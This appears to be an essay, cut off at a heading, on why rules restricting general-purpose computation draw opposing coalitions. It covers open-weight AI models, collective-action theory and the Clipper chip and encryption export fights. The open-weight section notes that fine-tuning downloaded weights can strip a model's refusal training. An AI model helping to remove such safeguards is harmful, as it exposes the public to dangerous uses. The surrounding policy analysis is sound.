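# Why safety restrictions on general-purpose computation provoke coalitions against them

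## What counts as restricting general-purpose computation?

A general-purpose computer can run any program. Laptops, servers, game consoles and phones are all general-purpose computers, although some of their makers try to hide this from owners. A restriction on general-purpose computation is a rule meant to prevent harm by limiting what these computers may run, or who may have them or certain programs. Governments have proposed such rules against secret communication, the copying of films and music, child abuse and, in the past few years, dangerous uses of artificial intelligence.

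Alliances of companies, engineers, civil-liberties groups and users have repeatedly opposed these proposals. One formed against the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government plan for encryption hardware whose keys the authorities could obtain. In July 2026 many technology companies signed a letter supporting freely downloadable AI models, after reports that US officials were considering banning American firms from using Chinese ones. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recounts this in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). "Coalition" here means any set of groups with different interests that act together for or against a rule, even if nobody has formally organised them.

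### Why no one can build a computer that runs everything but one program

Unlike a pocket calculator, which does only what its maker wired into it, a personal computer carries out whatever instructions somebody loads, even long after it has left the factory. It can do this because its designers separated the hardware from the software. *The Generative Internet*, by the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2006), traces most of the PC's usefulness to that separation. In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hacker congress in Berlin, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) explained why the separation also makes the PC awkward to regulate.

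Doctorow thinks lawmakers treat the computer like a car, when it is much closer to a wheel. People may argue over the evidence for banning hands-free phones in cars, but a car without the phone is still a car. In his view, lawmakers see a spreadsheet or a file-sharing program the same way, as a feature that the manufacturer could leave out. A legislature would refuse to regulate wheels to stop bank robbers from driving away, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

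A processor runs every program as a long sequence of the same few operations, such as add, compare, copy and jump. Removing an operation that a file-sharing program needs would also stop email from working. A filter that looks for the program's exact code will miss it if someone rewrites it or runs it inside another program that imitates a computer. Nor can a filter reliably work out what every program will do before letting it start. The mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

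So a ban that has to hold requires either supervising the whole machine or legally limiting who may have the program or the computer. Supervision means letting only approved programs run, and the owner must not be able to switch off the supervising software, since they could then run the banned program. Doctorow's talk is mostly about supervision. He describes a computer that its seller has turned into an "appliance" as "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". His January 2022 blog post *The battle for Ring Zero* distinguishes between a machine that cannot run a program and one that can but is designed not to, and so treats its user as a possible attacker.

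This probably proves less than Doctorow wants. He told the Berlin audience that banning particular programs would be wholly ineffective, but Zittrain had already offered an awkward example in DeCSS, a small program that unlocks DVDs and that a US court had found illegal. Zittrain wrote that Microsoft could easily send out a Windows update that stopped DeCSS from running, using the same methods as antivirus software. He meant this as a warning about what regulators might demand, but it also means that stopping one known program for most people is easy, which may be enough for a legislator. In 2022 Doctorow answered with a line from the computer scientist Ed Felten, that keeping honest users honest is like keeping tall users tall. That works against a rule aimed at determined copiers, since only one of them has to succeed for the file to spread everywhere, but it works less well where the harm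 grows with the number of casual users.

### Two forecasts about who would want the locks

Zittrain's paper is about "generativity", a technology's capacity to produce unplanned change through large, uncoordinated groups of people. Generativity depends on how much effort the technology saves, how many tasks it adapts to, and how easy it is to master and obtain. The Internet-connected PC did well on all of these, and Zittrain expected its users to give up much of its generativity.

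Zittrain's reason was security. The Internet had about 60,000 computers on it when the first famous worm spread in 1988, and over 353 million in 2005. Reported attacks roughly doubled every year from 1997 to 2003, and in 2004 the US centre that counted them stopped because they had become too common for the count to mean anything. In January 2003 a single worm infected 90% of one kind of Microsoft server within fifteen minutes. Zittrain pointed out that if a PC lets its owner run new code without understanding it, an attacker can take over that PC. He predicted that frightened consumers would therefore move to machines that run only what the seller approves. They would also undervalue the flexibility they were giving up, since hardly anyone chooses a computer for software that nobody has imagined yet. Regulators, who had mostly left PCs alone, could then use the new machines to control behaviour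 from a distance.

He cited TiVo as evidence that people would not mind locked-down computers. TiVo, a television recorder, was a PC running Linux, locked so that owners could not add programs or freely copy recordings off it. Most owners did not know they had bought a computer, and they loved it. Zittrain (2008) repeated the forecast of mass demand for lockdown, and Zittrain (2009), in *Law and Technology*, called the openly reprogrammable PC an anomaly of about thirty years.

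Doctorow saw the entertainment industry as only the first group to ask for restrictions on general-purpose computers, and a weak one, since few legislators care much about copyright. As cars, radios, medical devices and gene sequencers became computers, he expected far more powerful interests to ask for the same thing. They would want a machine that runs every program except the ones that frighten them. He admitted that some of those programs would frighten him too.

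The disagreement matters for predicting coalitions, because if Zittrain is right, ordinary users could be recruited to support the restriction. By 2022 Doctorow had moved a little in that direction. He reported that many technologists on his own side make exceptions for workplace systems that stop staff from stealing customer data, for protecting unskilled users from malicious apps, and increasingly for software that catches cheats in online games. In *Not a war on computing*, a reply to the 2011 talk, EFF-Austin doubted that there was a war at all. It argued that the industry needs fast, infinitely adaptable processors too badly to abolish them, and that storage and heavy processing would instead move off people's desks and into the cloud. That was a good guess, since locked phones, services on remote servers and PCs that still run nearly anything now exist side by side.

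### Six places where a rule can take hold

A rule about software has to bind somebody, and whom it binds strongly affects who objects. The place where a rule binds is its control point, and there are six main ones.

The DeCSS ruling restricted publication. Websites could no longer lawfully offer the program, but existing copies still worked. Sellers can also restrict devices before customers buy them, as the American phone carrier Cingular did when it set some of its phones to run only software with an approved digital signature. Rules can apply to network services too, as when a California court ordered Napster, which kept a central directory of users' music files, to filter out unauthorised ones.

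Further down, the operating system decides which programs may start. According to Doctorow, Apple blocked VPNs, which hide a person's traffic from state monitoring, from its App Store when China moved against them. iPhones there get their apps from that store, so most owners could no longer install a VPN. The standard example of a restriction at the chip level is Palladium, an idea from Microsoft engineers around 2002. A second, sealed processor would record which software the computer had loaded at start-up and send a report with an unforgeable signature to any remote party that asked. A bank or film service could then refuse machines that ran anything unapproved. Doctorow noted twenty years later that nobody was doing "the full Palladium". Finally, restrictions can target users, whom the music industry sued directly for sharing files.

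Zittrain thought those lawsuits were bad policy because he thought the copyright law behind them was bad, but he observed that they did little damage to PCs or the network. A law that punishes copying or email fraud doesn't restrict computation, because it leaves every computer as capable as before. Banning possession of a program, or of a computer without a lock, does restrict computation, even though the ban also applies to users.

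Publishers are few and easy to find, so rules are easy to enforce against them, but those rules don't affect copies already in circulation or publishers abroad. Rules enforced through the operating system or the chip can reach those copies, but they require supervising everything else on the machine. Rules at one point of control also tend to lead to rules at the next. Doctorow compares copyright law to the old woman who swallowed a spider to catch a fly. Sellers locked the files, users found the keys, and legislators then made it illegal to extract the keys, to tell anyone how, or to host them.

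### Open-weight models

An AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on large amounts of text and other data. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, places models on a scale from those that outsiders cannot use, through chat apps and paid programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and finally full release of weights, code and training data. Most models that people call "open source" have downloadable weights but are not fully released.

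Running a model on your own hardware, which engineers call local inference, requires the file of weights, a program that does the arithmetic, and enough memory. The file's size in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Twenty billion weights at four bits each take up 10 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, while a trillion take up 500 gigabytes and need a server. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) accordingly separates models that need specialised hardware from those that run on a personal device. Once the file is on the disk, the model runs without an internet connection and its developer does not see the questions or the answers, which is a large part of the attraction for a hospital or a law firm.

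The owner of the file can also change the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning). This can teach it to handle a minority language or draft contracts, but the same procedure can also undo the training that made the original refuse dangerous requests. Developers can limit a model's harmful abilities from the start by leaving harmful material out of the training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities.

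A developer can shut off a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights it has released. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every customer's nationality in real time, so it switched both off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Developers can control open weights only before release. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek has a risk-management framework that restricts when it will open the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). After release, sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies. This stops many casual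 users but hardly anyone determined, because other people have kept the file or posted it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

A rule against using a particular open-weight model at home therefore faces the older problem, because the model is a file and a program on an ordinary computer. The stakes have risen as the models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that two leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Hedlin adds that most of the capable open models are Chinese, which puts their publishers beyond the direct reach of American or European law.

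### What would count as evidence

A test of whether such restrictions provoke coalitions has to include ones that people accepted, because the famous cases are usually famous for the fight over them. TiVo's locks and Cingular's signed software are candidates, but imperfect ones, because a company chose them and customers could buy something else. Government restrictions that passed quietly are a better comparison.

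Another explanation to rule out is that companies oppose most rules that cost them money. If that were all, the opponents would be the firms that pay, and an equally expensive rule that didn't affect computers would meet the same resistance. Opposition from people with nothing to sell, such as cryptographers or human-rights groups, or from a firm that stood to gain from the rule, suggests that they object to restricting computation itself. Even when a proposal collapses, the coalition against it may not be the cause. Some proposals collapse because the technology fails or an election intervenes, and open letters make little difference.

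The hardest test is Zittrain's forecast that users will want locks after a security failure. If he is right, support for restrictions should grow after each serious failure, and the groups that defended open machines should lose members to the other side.

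## Why do rules of this kind unite people who agree on little else?

Most people who stand to gain or lose from a government rule do nothing about it. The economist Mancur Olson showed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that we should expect this if people are rational and self-interested. If a campaign wins a lower fuel tax, a motorist benefits whether or not she contributed, and her few dollars would not have changed the result. So she gives nothing, and neither do the other motorists, although all of them would be better off if everyone contributed.

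Olson saw two ways around this problem. In a small group, one member's share of the gain may be large enough to make acting alone worthwhile. A large group can offer its members benefits that outsiders can't get. American doctors joined their medical association largely for its journal and for help in fighting malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Most industries are small groups. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. But business as a whole is a large group with the same problem as motorists, and Olson rated its two general lobbies no stronger than the trade union federation or the doctors' association.

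### An invented rule

Suppose a rule requires 20 firms to spend $10 million a year each on safety, $200 million in all. It gives 330 million people expected safety benefits worth $1 billion a year, about $3 each. In this invented example, the rule produces five dollars of benefit for every dollar of cost.

Now suppose that $50,000 of lobbying can raise or lower the chance of the rule passing by one percentage point. That point is worth $100,000 a year to each firm, so any of them would pay the full $50,000 even if the other 19 gave nothing. It is worth three cents to each citizen and $10 million to all citizens together, but nobody can raise the $50,000 from them, because a citizen who gives nothing still gets the safety.

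The firms have a milder form of the same problem. If a point cost $150,000, no firm would buy it alone, although the 20 together would gain $2 million. Olson expected small groups to act, but to do less than would be best for the group, and he expected the largest members to pay more than their share.

If the rule were widened to cover everyone who publishes or runs a certain kind of software, it would also cost 1,000 universities and hospitals $100,000 each, and require unpaid work worth $2,000 each from 50,000 volunteers who write the software.

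| Who | How many | Effect on each, per year | Total | Value to each of one percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 20 | –$10 million | –$200 million | $100,000 |
| Universities and hospitals | 1,000 | –$100,000 | –$100 million | $1,000 |
| Volunteers | 50,000 | –$2,000 | –$100 million | $20 |
| Public | 330 million | +$3 | +$1 billion | 3 cents |

The cost has doubled to $400 million, and the rule is still well worth having, but the politics are much worse. The volunteers can easily organize against it, although going by the last column they should stay at home like the motorists. They already have mailing lists, shared code and conferences, built for writing software, and can use them to organize a petition with little extra effort. This is another example of Olson's by-product theory. Universities and hospitals already pay people to talk to legislators.

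The newcomers can also make the firms' complaint more credible. A legislator learns little when twenty companies object to a bill that costs them money, but may suspect a problem with the bill when a children's hospital objects too. There is some evidence that diverse coalitions are more effective. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) cites a study by Lorenz of bills introduced in the US Congress between 2005 and 2014. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if groups with diverse interests backed it, but the size of the coalition and its members' campaign money showed no such link. Lorenz studied support for bills, and blocking one may work differently.

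### Where the rule falls in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation into four types, according to whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a few identifiable groups or on nearly everyone. The lawyer James DeLong names the types in *Models of Regulation* (1982), his review of the 1980 book in which Wilson set them out. The examples below come from a teaching handout by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001).

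| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

The invented rule starts in the entrepreneurial cell, where a few firms pay, everyone benefits a little, and a politician or campaigner has to rouse people who have little reason to care. Legislators who propose safety rules for software usually think their rules belong in this cell, and such laws do pass.

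A rule on general-purpose technology rarely stays in one political category, because its category depends on where the control is applied. A rule that binds a few publishers produces entrepreneurial politics. Putting the same duty in the operating system places a small burden on every computer owner, which moves the rule towards majoritarian politics. If the duty is a licence that large firms can easily afford and small ones can't, the result is client politics, since the large firms gain protection from rivals while each customer pays a little more. When film studios ask for copy protection that computer makers must build, both sides have a lot at stake and hire lobbyists.

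Amendments can also change a rule's place in Wilson's scheme. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) points out that the scheme classifies changes in policy, according to whether each change spreads or concentrates costs and benefits. Exempting universities and hospitals from the invented rule would put most of the cost back on the firms. A disaster can concentrate the benefits, since the families of victims have far more than $3 at stake.

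DeLong relays an awkward question about the typology from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asks what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. One can list the factories affected by a limit on smoke, but nobody can list the uses affected by a limit on what computers may run. People who write or depend on software therefore can't tell whether they will bear the costs, and many will sensibly assume that they will. This is probably why such rules attract opponents so early, often before anyone has estimated a cost.

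### Bootleggers, Baptists and the word "no"

The costs of a rule can explain who joins a coalition against it, but not how people with opposed values stay on the same side. The economist Bruce Yandle offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. He had gone to work for the government expecting to teach regulators economics, but found that companies were sometimes afraid he would succeed in abolishing costly rules.

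Yandle's example was the law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, which gives legislators a reason they can repeat in public. Bootleggers support it because it shuts their competitors for a day. The two groups don't have to like each other, or even meet. Yandle thought industries generally want regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses, and that a well-made rule can do this while seeming to serve only the public.

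A coalition against a rule, like one in favour of it, can unite people whose reasons have nothing to do with each other. A cryptographer who believes in private conversation and a company that wants to sell encryption abroad can both want the same restriction removed.

Supporters of a safety rule have to agree on what it requires, whom it applies to and who checks compliance, while opponents only have to agree to reject it, which is compatible with almost any set of beliefs. The opponents' disagreements emerge when a legislator asks what they would accept instead. A company may be happy with an export licence that a cryptographer finds intolerable.

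The moral argument that works also depends on the audience. *Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, by an economist who served in several US administrations, concluded that these alliances are universal but that the winning moral, or "Baptist", argument varies greatly from one administration to the next. A coalition with varied members has more arguments to choose from.

### Coalitions that last

The alliances Yandle described could end the day after the vote. The political scientist Paul Sabatier was more interested in alliances that last for decades, and he and Hank Jenkins-Smith built the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s to study them. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, define such a coalition as people who share "policy core beliefs" and coordinate to a non-trivial degree. Policy core beliefs concern one subject, such as water or encryption. They sit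 between deep core beliefs, which are about values in general, and secondary beliefs, which are about details.

A libertarian and a socialist have different deep core beliefs, but they can share the policy core belief that a computer's owner should decide what runs on it. That may be enough to unite them on this one subject.

Sabatier's framework also explains how such people overcome Olson's problem. Allies who think alike need less time to agree. Many coordinate only weakly, by swapping information or adjusting what they do, which takes little effort. In a bitter conflict, people also exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, a tendency called the "devil shift", so doing nothing seems more harmful than it is. In the invented example, a volunteer who thinks the rule is the first step towards banning her hobby believes she has far more than $2,000 at stake.

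The advocacy coalition framework predicts that who sides with whom in a major dispute stays fairly stable for a decade or so, and that people give up details before their core policy beliefs. It also predicts that leaders of groups organised around a cause have less room to change position than leaders of groups organised around material interests. If so, a government that wants to split a coalition would do better to offer concessions to the companies than to the civil-liberties groups. The evidence for these predictions is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt cite some studies that found stable membership and others that found defections. Researchers are still revising the framework, most recently in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a volume edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025).

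### Both sides say "capture"

Supporters of a restriction tend to say that industry captured the regulator and weakened the rule, while opponents tend to say that a few large firms captured it and wrote the rule to keep out smaller ones. Both accusations came up again in the July 2026 dispute over open-weight models.

*Law Proofing the Future (2026)*, a law article, quotes a definition of regulatory capture that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That is too broad to settle an argument, since it would include the volunteers' petition. The article's account of how capture happens is more useful. Technology changes quickly, firms know more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources, so dominant firms can promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that competitors built differently will struggle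 to comply. This need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* points out. That paper opposes a central AI regulator, yet it observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers against rivals.

A rule that suits a firm is weak evidence of capture, because the same rule may suit the public, and a firm that already meets a sensible standard will favour it. Showing capture requires evidence that the firm's efforts changed the rule and that the change made it worse for everyone else. The devil shift, the tendency of political opponents to see each other as more malicious and powerful than they are, is another reason to discount the charge, whichever side makes it.

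Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for one form of capture, in which firms win by overwhelming officials with technical material. They counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government dockets about AI. For comments of equal length, universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses, and over three times as many legal sources, so firms may leave the formal arguing to their associations.

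The result makes it less likely that firms capture AI regulators through written comments alone. It doesn't rule out capture, because firms also have lobbyists, the press and testimony to Congress, and because a count of citations doesn't measure influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research in which business commenters had disproportionate influence on final rules across the US government. They set aside 10,452 short submissions, about four-fifths of them from individuals. That was reasonable for a study of evidence, but it excludes most of the people who make a coalition over computing unusual.

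### Money, ideology or bad drafting

If these coalitions form because of how a rule's burdens are distributed, they should be larger when the rule burdens more unrelated groups. Other explanations lead to different predictions.

The most cynical explanation is that companies fund the groups that appear to object on principle. Bertrand and colleagues matched donations by the foundations of large American companies to comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016. In the year after a donation, the nonprofit that received it was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the donor. Its comments were also more similar to the donor's, and when it had commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to what the donor had written. The comparison controls for pairs of firms and nonprofits that are always active on the same issues.

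Bertrand and colleagues suggest that the nonprofit may be selling its opinion, or that the firm may be paying for a group that already agreed with it to express its views. Either way, an official who doesn't know about the grant will mistake the two for independent voices. The study covers all kinds of regulation, so it doesn't show how often this happens in computing. Unlike the other explanations, the money explanation predicts that a group will speak up after a grant, and fall silent or change its mind when the donor does. It doesn't easily account for unpaid programmers and academics who have no donor.

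Shared ideology would be a different explanation. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed American technology entrepreneurs and traced their distinctive politics partly to shared predispositions. These entrepreneurs are liberal on taxes and redistribution but very conservative on regulation, and over 75% of the founders rejected libertarianism outright, according to Crooked Timber's *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*. But unlike the volunteers in the example, founders have money at stake. Ordinary staff may have influence through their employers. In *Unique values among workers in tech*, a researcher told the Institute for Futures Studies that technology firms have strong reasons to heed their workers' liberal values.

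If ideology drives the opposition, engineers should object from the first draft, even to technology rules that don't burden them, and no amendment should satisfy them. They should also be a recognisable bloc. However, *The high-tech elite* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) found that technology workers in Europe hold liberal values but are neither wholly distinct from other people nor all alike. Engineers' ideology also doesn't explain why hospitals join the opposition.

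Finally, the rules may just be badly written, for reasons common to much regulation. Yandle noticed that regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because these involve fewer decisions to get wrong and are easier to enforce. One such rule made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have cost much less. DeLong reports that Wilson thought officials write rules for even the most remote possibilities because they fear catastrophe or ridicule.

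If the problem is poor drafting, a competent redraft should lead most of the coalition to drop its opposition with little loss of safety. If the difficulty lies in the general-purpose computer itself, any exemption wide enough to satisfy the volunteers and the hospitals will also let through much of what the rule was meant to stop. Researchers can test these explanations by following a bill through its amendments and checking who leaves the coalition at each one and how much of the original protection remains.

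## How was the Clipper chip defeated, and what ended encryption export controls?

The American dispute over encryption in the 1990s is a good case for studying how a coalition responds to changes in a rule, because the government revised its plan several times and usually offered companies something new. Officials wanted police and intelligence agencies to keep reading messages that ordinary computers could now encrypt.

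Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. Engineers measure keys in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. An eavesdropper can always try every key, so the security of even a perfectly designed system depends on how long that search takes.

Until the 1970s almost all customers for encryption were governments and armies. Then the US government adopted a 56-bit standard, DES, for its unclassified data, and academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email.

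No American law stopped anyone from using encryption tools within the United States. According to Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, the government never seriously asked Congress for one. Officials relied on export controls instead, and in 1993 they also tried to fill the market with encryption that the police could decrypt. Whitfield Diffie, who co-invented public-key cryptography, took part in the dispute.

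### A telephone chip with a spare key

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (April 16, 1993) announced the Clipper chip, which manufacturers could build into devices that attached to ordinary telephones. The chip offered stronger encryption than most products then on sale, with key escrow, meaning that someone other than the user kept a copy of the key. The scheme was voluntary, but the White House also directed the Attorney General to buy several thousand of the devices with money from forfeited assets. Officials hoped that government orders would make the chip the normal choice.

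The factory gave each chip a serial number and its own secret "unit key". The government split each unit key in half and stored one half with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and the other with the Treasury. A dishonest official at either agency could do nothing with only one half.

For each secure call, the two devices agreed on a new 80-bit session key. Each chip also produced a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a number calculated from other data so that a receiver can detect errors or tampering. The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the chips shared.

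To listen to a call, police first had to record it and its access field. They opened the field with the family key, read the serial number and took it to the two agencies with proof of their legal authority. Each agency returned its half of the unit key. Police combined the halves and used the unit key to decrypt the session key, which they then used to decrypt the call.

Key escrow worked only if callers sent the access field, and callers with something to hide had a reason to omit it. The designers therefore built the receiving chip so that it would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid field.

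### Why 65,536 possibilities were too few

The receiving chip didn't have the other chip's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the field's 80 encrypted bits held the session key. It could only check whether the 16-bit checksum was right.

While testing a laptop prototype from the National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system, Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, realized that its 16-bit checksum was too short to prevent cheating. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) explained that the checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has one chance in 65,536 of passing. A cheat can generate random strings and test them on his own device until one passes. Each test took about 38 milliseconds, so the search took 42 minutes on average. With 60 devices, it would take under 45 seconds. The person at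 the other end would notice nothing, and a wiretapper who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and a meaningless key.

With a 32-bit checksum, the same search on one device would have taken about five years, and with 64 bits it would have taken billions of years. But the 128-bit field was already full, and enlarging it meant redesigning chips, protocols and applications. Blaze suggested making room by leaving 16 bits of the session key out of the field and letting the police guess them. Devices could also have been made to lock after too many invalid fields, but then a vandal could have disabled other people's equipment by sending noise.

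Two people who both wanted to cheat didn't need to search for a valid field. The sender could leave the field out, and the receiver's device could generate a valid one and feed it back to itself, which a longer checksum would not prevent.

Blaze was careful not to overstate what this proved. The forty-two-minute delay made the trick impractical for telephone calls, the government's richest source of wiretaps. The trick also put no honest user at risk, since it only shut out the police. NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had known about the bypass and accepted it because it required "substantial time and trouble". That was a reasonable engineering answer but a poor political one, since officials had been asking the public to trust a secret design on the word of the people who made it.

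Historians disagree about how much Blaze's discovery mattered. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, call it the "final death blow" to the chip. But Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people involved, and none named it as the decisive cause. They point out that the government was still promoting key escrow three years later. Both accounts can be right, because by January 1995 the *Wall Street Journal* was quoting an analyst who called the Clipper chip dead, while the policy continued in other forms.

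### Who joined, and what they wanted

The chip was unpopular before Blaze published. When NIST asked for public comments in 1993, two of the 320 it received were favourable. In a CNN/*Time* poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip. One electronic petition collected over 50,000 signatures, at a time when few people had email.

| Group | Some of its members | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
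| Computer and software firms | Apple, IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft, Lotus, RSA Data Security | One strong product to sell everywhere, and no compulsory chip from a single supplier |
| Cryptographers | Diffie, Martin Hellman, Ronald Rivest, Bruce Schneier | Designs that outsiders could inspect, and no third party holding keys |
| Civil-liberties groups | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Electronic Privacy Information Center, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility | No government store of keys, and a public debate before a decision |
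| Cypherpunks, an online network of programmers | Eric Hughes | Strong encryption for everybody, with or without official approval |
| Members of Congress | Patrick Leahy, Maria Cantwell, later Conrad Burns and Bob Goodlatte | Privacy for some, exports and online commerce for others |

Some of these objections were about procedure. On the day of the announcement, EFF (1993) complained that the administration had called for a broad review of encryption policy after deciding the most important question. Others came from a suspicion that the government would later ban encryption without escrow. The White House would not promise that it would stay legal, and said only that this was a question for the review. The suspicion was well founded. Jarvis and Martin record that a classified FBI report of 1992 had proposed banning any encryption that the police couldn't open.

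The coalition's members disagreed about wiretapping. In a May 1993 letter to President Clinton, a working group of companies and privacy advocates accepted that national security and law enforcement had legitimate needs. Hughes called the plan the ears of Big Brother. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security and lobbied against the policy for years, later said he had always thought the government should have some capability of this kind. AT&T had agreed to put the Clipper chip in its secure telephone, and the cypherpunks tried to organise a boycott of the company, but it also employed Blaze and belonged to the industry groups that criticised the plan.

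These groups shared some money and staff work as well as their opposition. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility organised a letter from more than three dozen experts in January 1994. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, recalls that Microsoft steered the lobbying through trade associations it dominated, and that technology firms supported civil-liberties groups for their own business reasons. Baker was on the losing side, which may colour his account, but the Center for Democracy and Technology, one of the most effective of those groups, did have industry funding.

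### The wiretap law that passed anyway

The same people failed to stop the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994. The FBI feared that digital telephone exchanges would make wiretaps impossible, so CALEA requires telephone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority can tap them.

Privacy advocates won two limits on the law. The first exempts "information services", which at the time covered email and online services, so software companies and the early Internet had no duty to build in wiretap access. The second says that a telephone company needn't decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and can undo it. The committee reports added that a company could offer encryption to which it kept no key. Kehl and colleagues count this as an important win for the defenders of encryption, while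 Diffie and Landau consider the law a major victory for the government, which got its wiretaps built into the network.

CALEA bound a small number of companies that the government already regulated, and Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to their equipment. It did not require changes to anyone's computer. Without the exemption, the law would have put the same duty on every firm and volunteer that wrote communication software, and the opposition would probably have resembled the one against Clipper. The bargain was still painful for some of the people who made it. Jerry Berman, who had negotiated it for EFF, left the organisation soon afterwards and founded the Center for Democracy and Technology. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission narrowed the exemption by extending CALEA to broadband providers and to Internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone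 network.

### What the 40-bit limit cost

Export controls were older than the Clipper chip and had more effect on what people could buy. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so an exporter needed a licence naming the product and the customer. Posting a program on the Internet counted as exporting it, and Zimmermann spent three years under criminal investigation because foreigners had obtained PGP. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about a cryptography textbook, the State Department told him he could export the book freely but not a disk containing the same code.

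In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security to quickly approve products for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. Keys that short gave little protection to a personnel file, but they still hindered intelligence agencies, which have a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording.

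The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, because many firms sold the same weak version at home and abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a stronger version at home would have meant paying to write two versions, making them work together, and letting foreign customers see that theirs was the weaker one.

In 1993 the software companies' trade group, the Software Publishers Association, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute projected losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Both organisations were arguing for repeal, and a range as wide as the institute's is a guess. Baker recalls that nobody looked closely at the companies' claim that foreigners would refuse American products with escrowed keys, and that the NSA was in no position to dispute it: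 "Nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies". The evidence that foreign products were available was stronger. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found over 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption in nearly 70 countries, with products about as good as the American ones.

Officials thought export controls were useful even if people could get the same encryption abroad, because the controls didn't need to stop every skilled programmer. The NSA cared about what Microsoft shipped to millions of people who would never install anything else. Baker says the agency would gladly have accepted a world in which only companies with sales under $10 million a year wrote encryption software, because small firms made mistakes it could exploit. PGP was hard to use, and Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House committee on encryption, remembers it as "background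 noise". Judged by their effect on widely used software, the controls worked for a long time, and Diffie and Landau count forty successful years out of fifty.

More awkward criticism for the administration came from a study that Congress had requested from the National Research Council, which advises it on science. Many of the panel's sixteen members were former officials, and thirteen members received security clearances. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harm, and that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States. Opponents of the policy had expected the panel to back the administration. The panel also thought that secret evidence wasn't needed to settle the question, which made it harder for officials to say that critics would change their minds if they knew what the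 agencies knew. The panel was more cautious on exports, and wanted 56-bit DES to be easy to export and the remaining controls to be relaxed in stages but kept.

### An offer that split the companies

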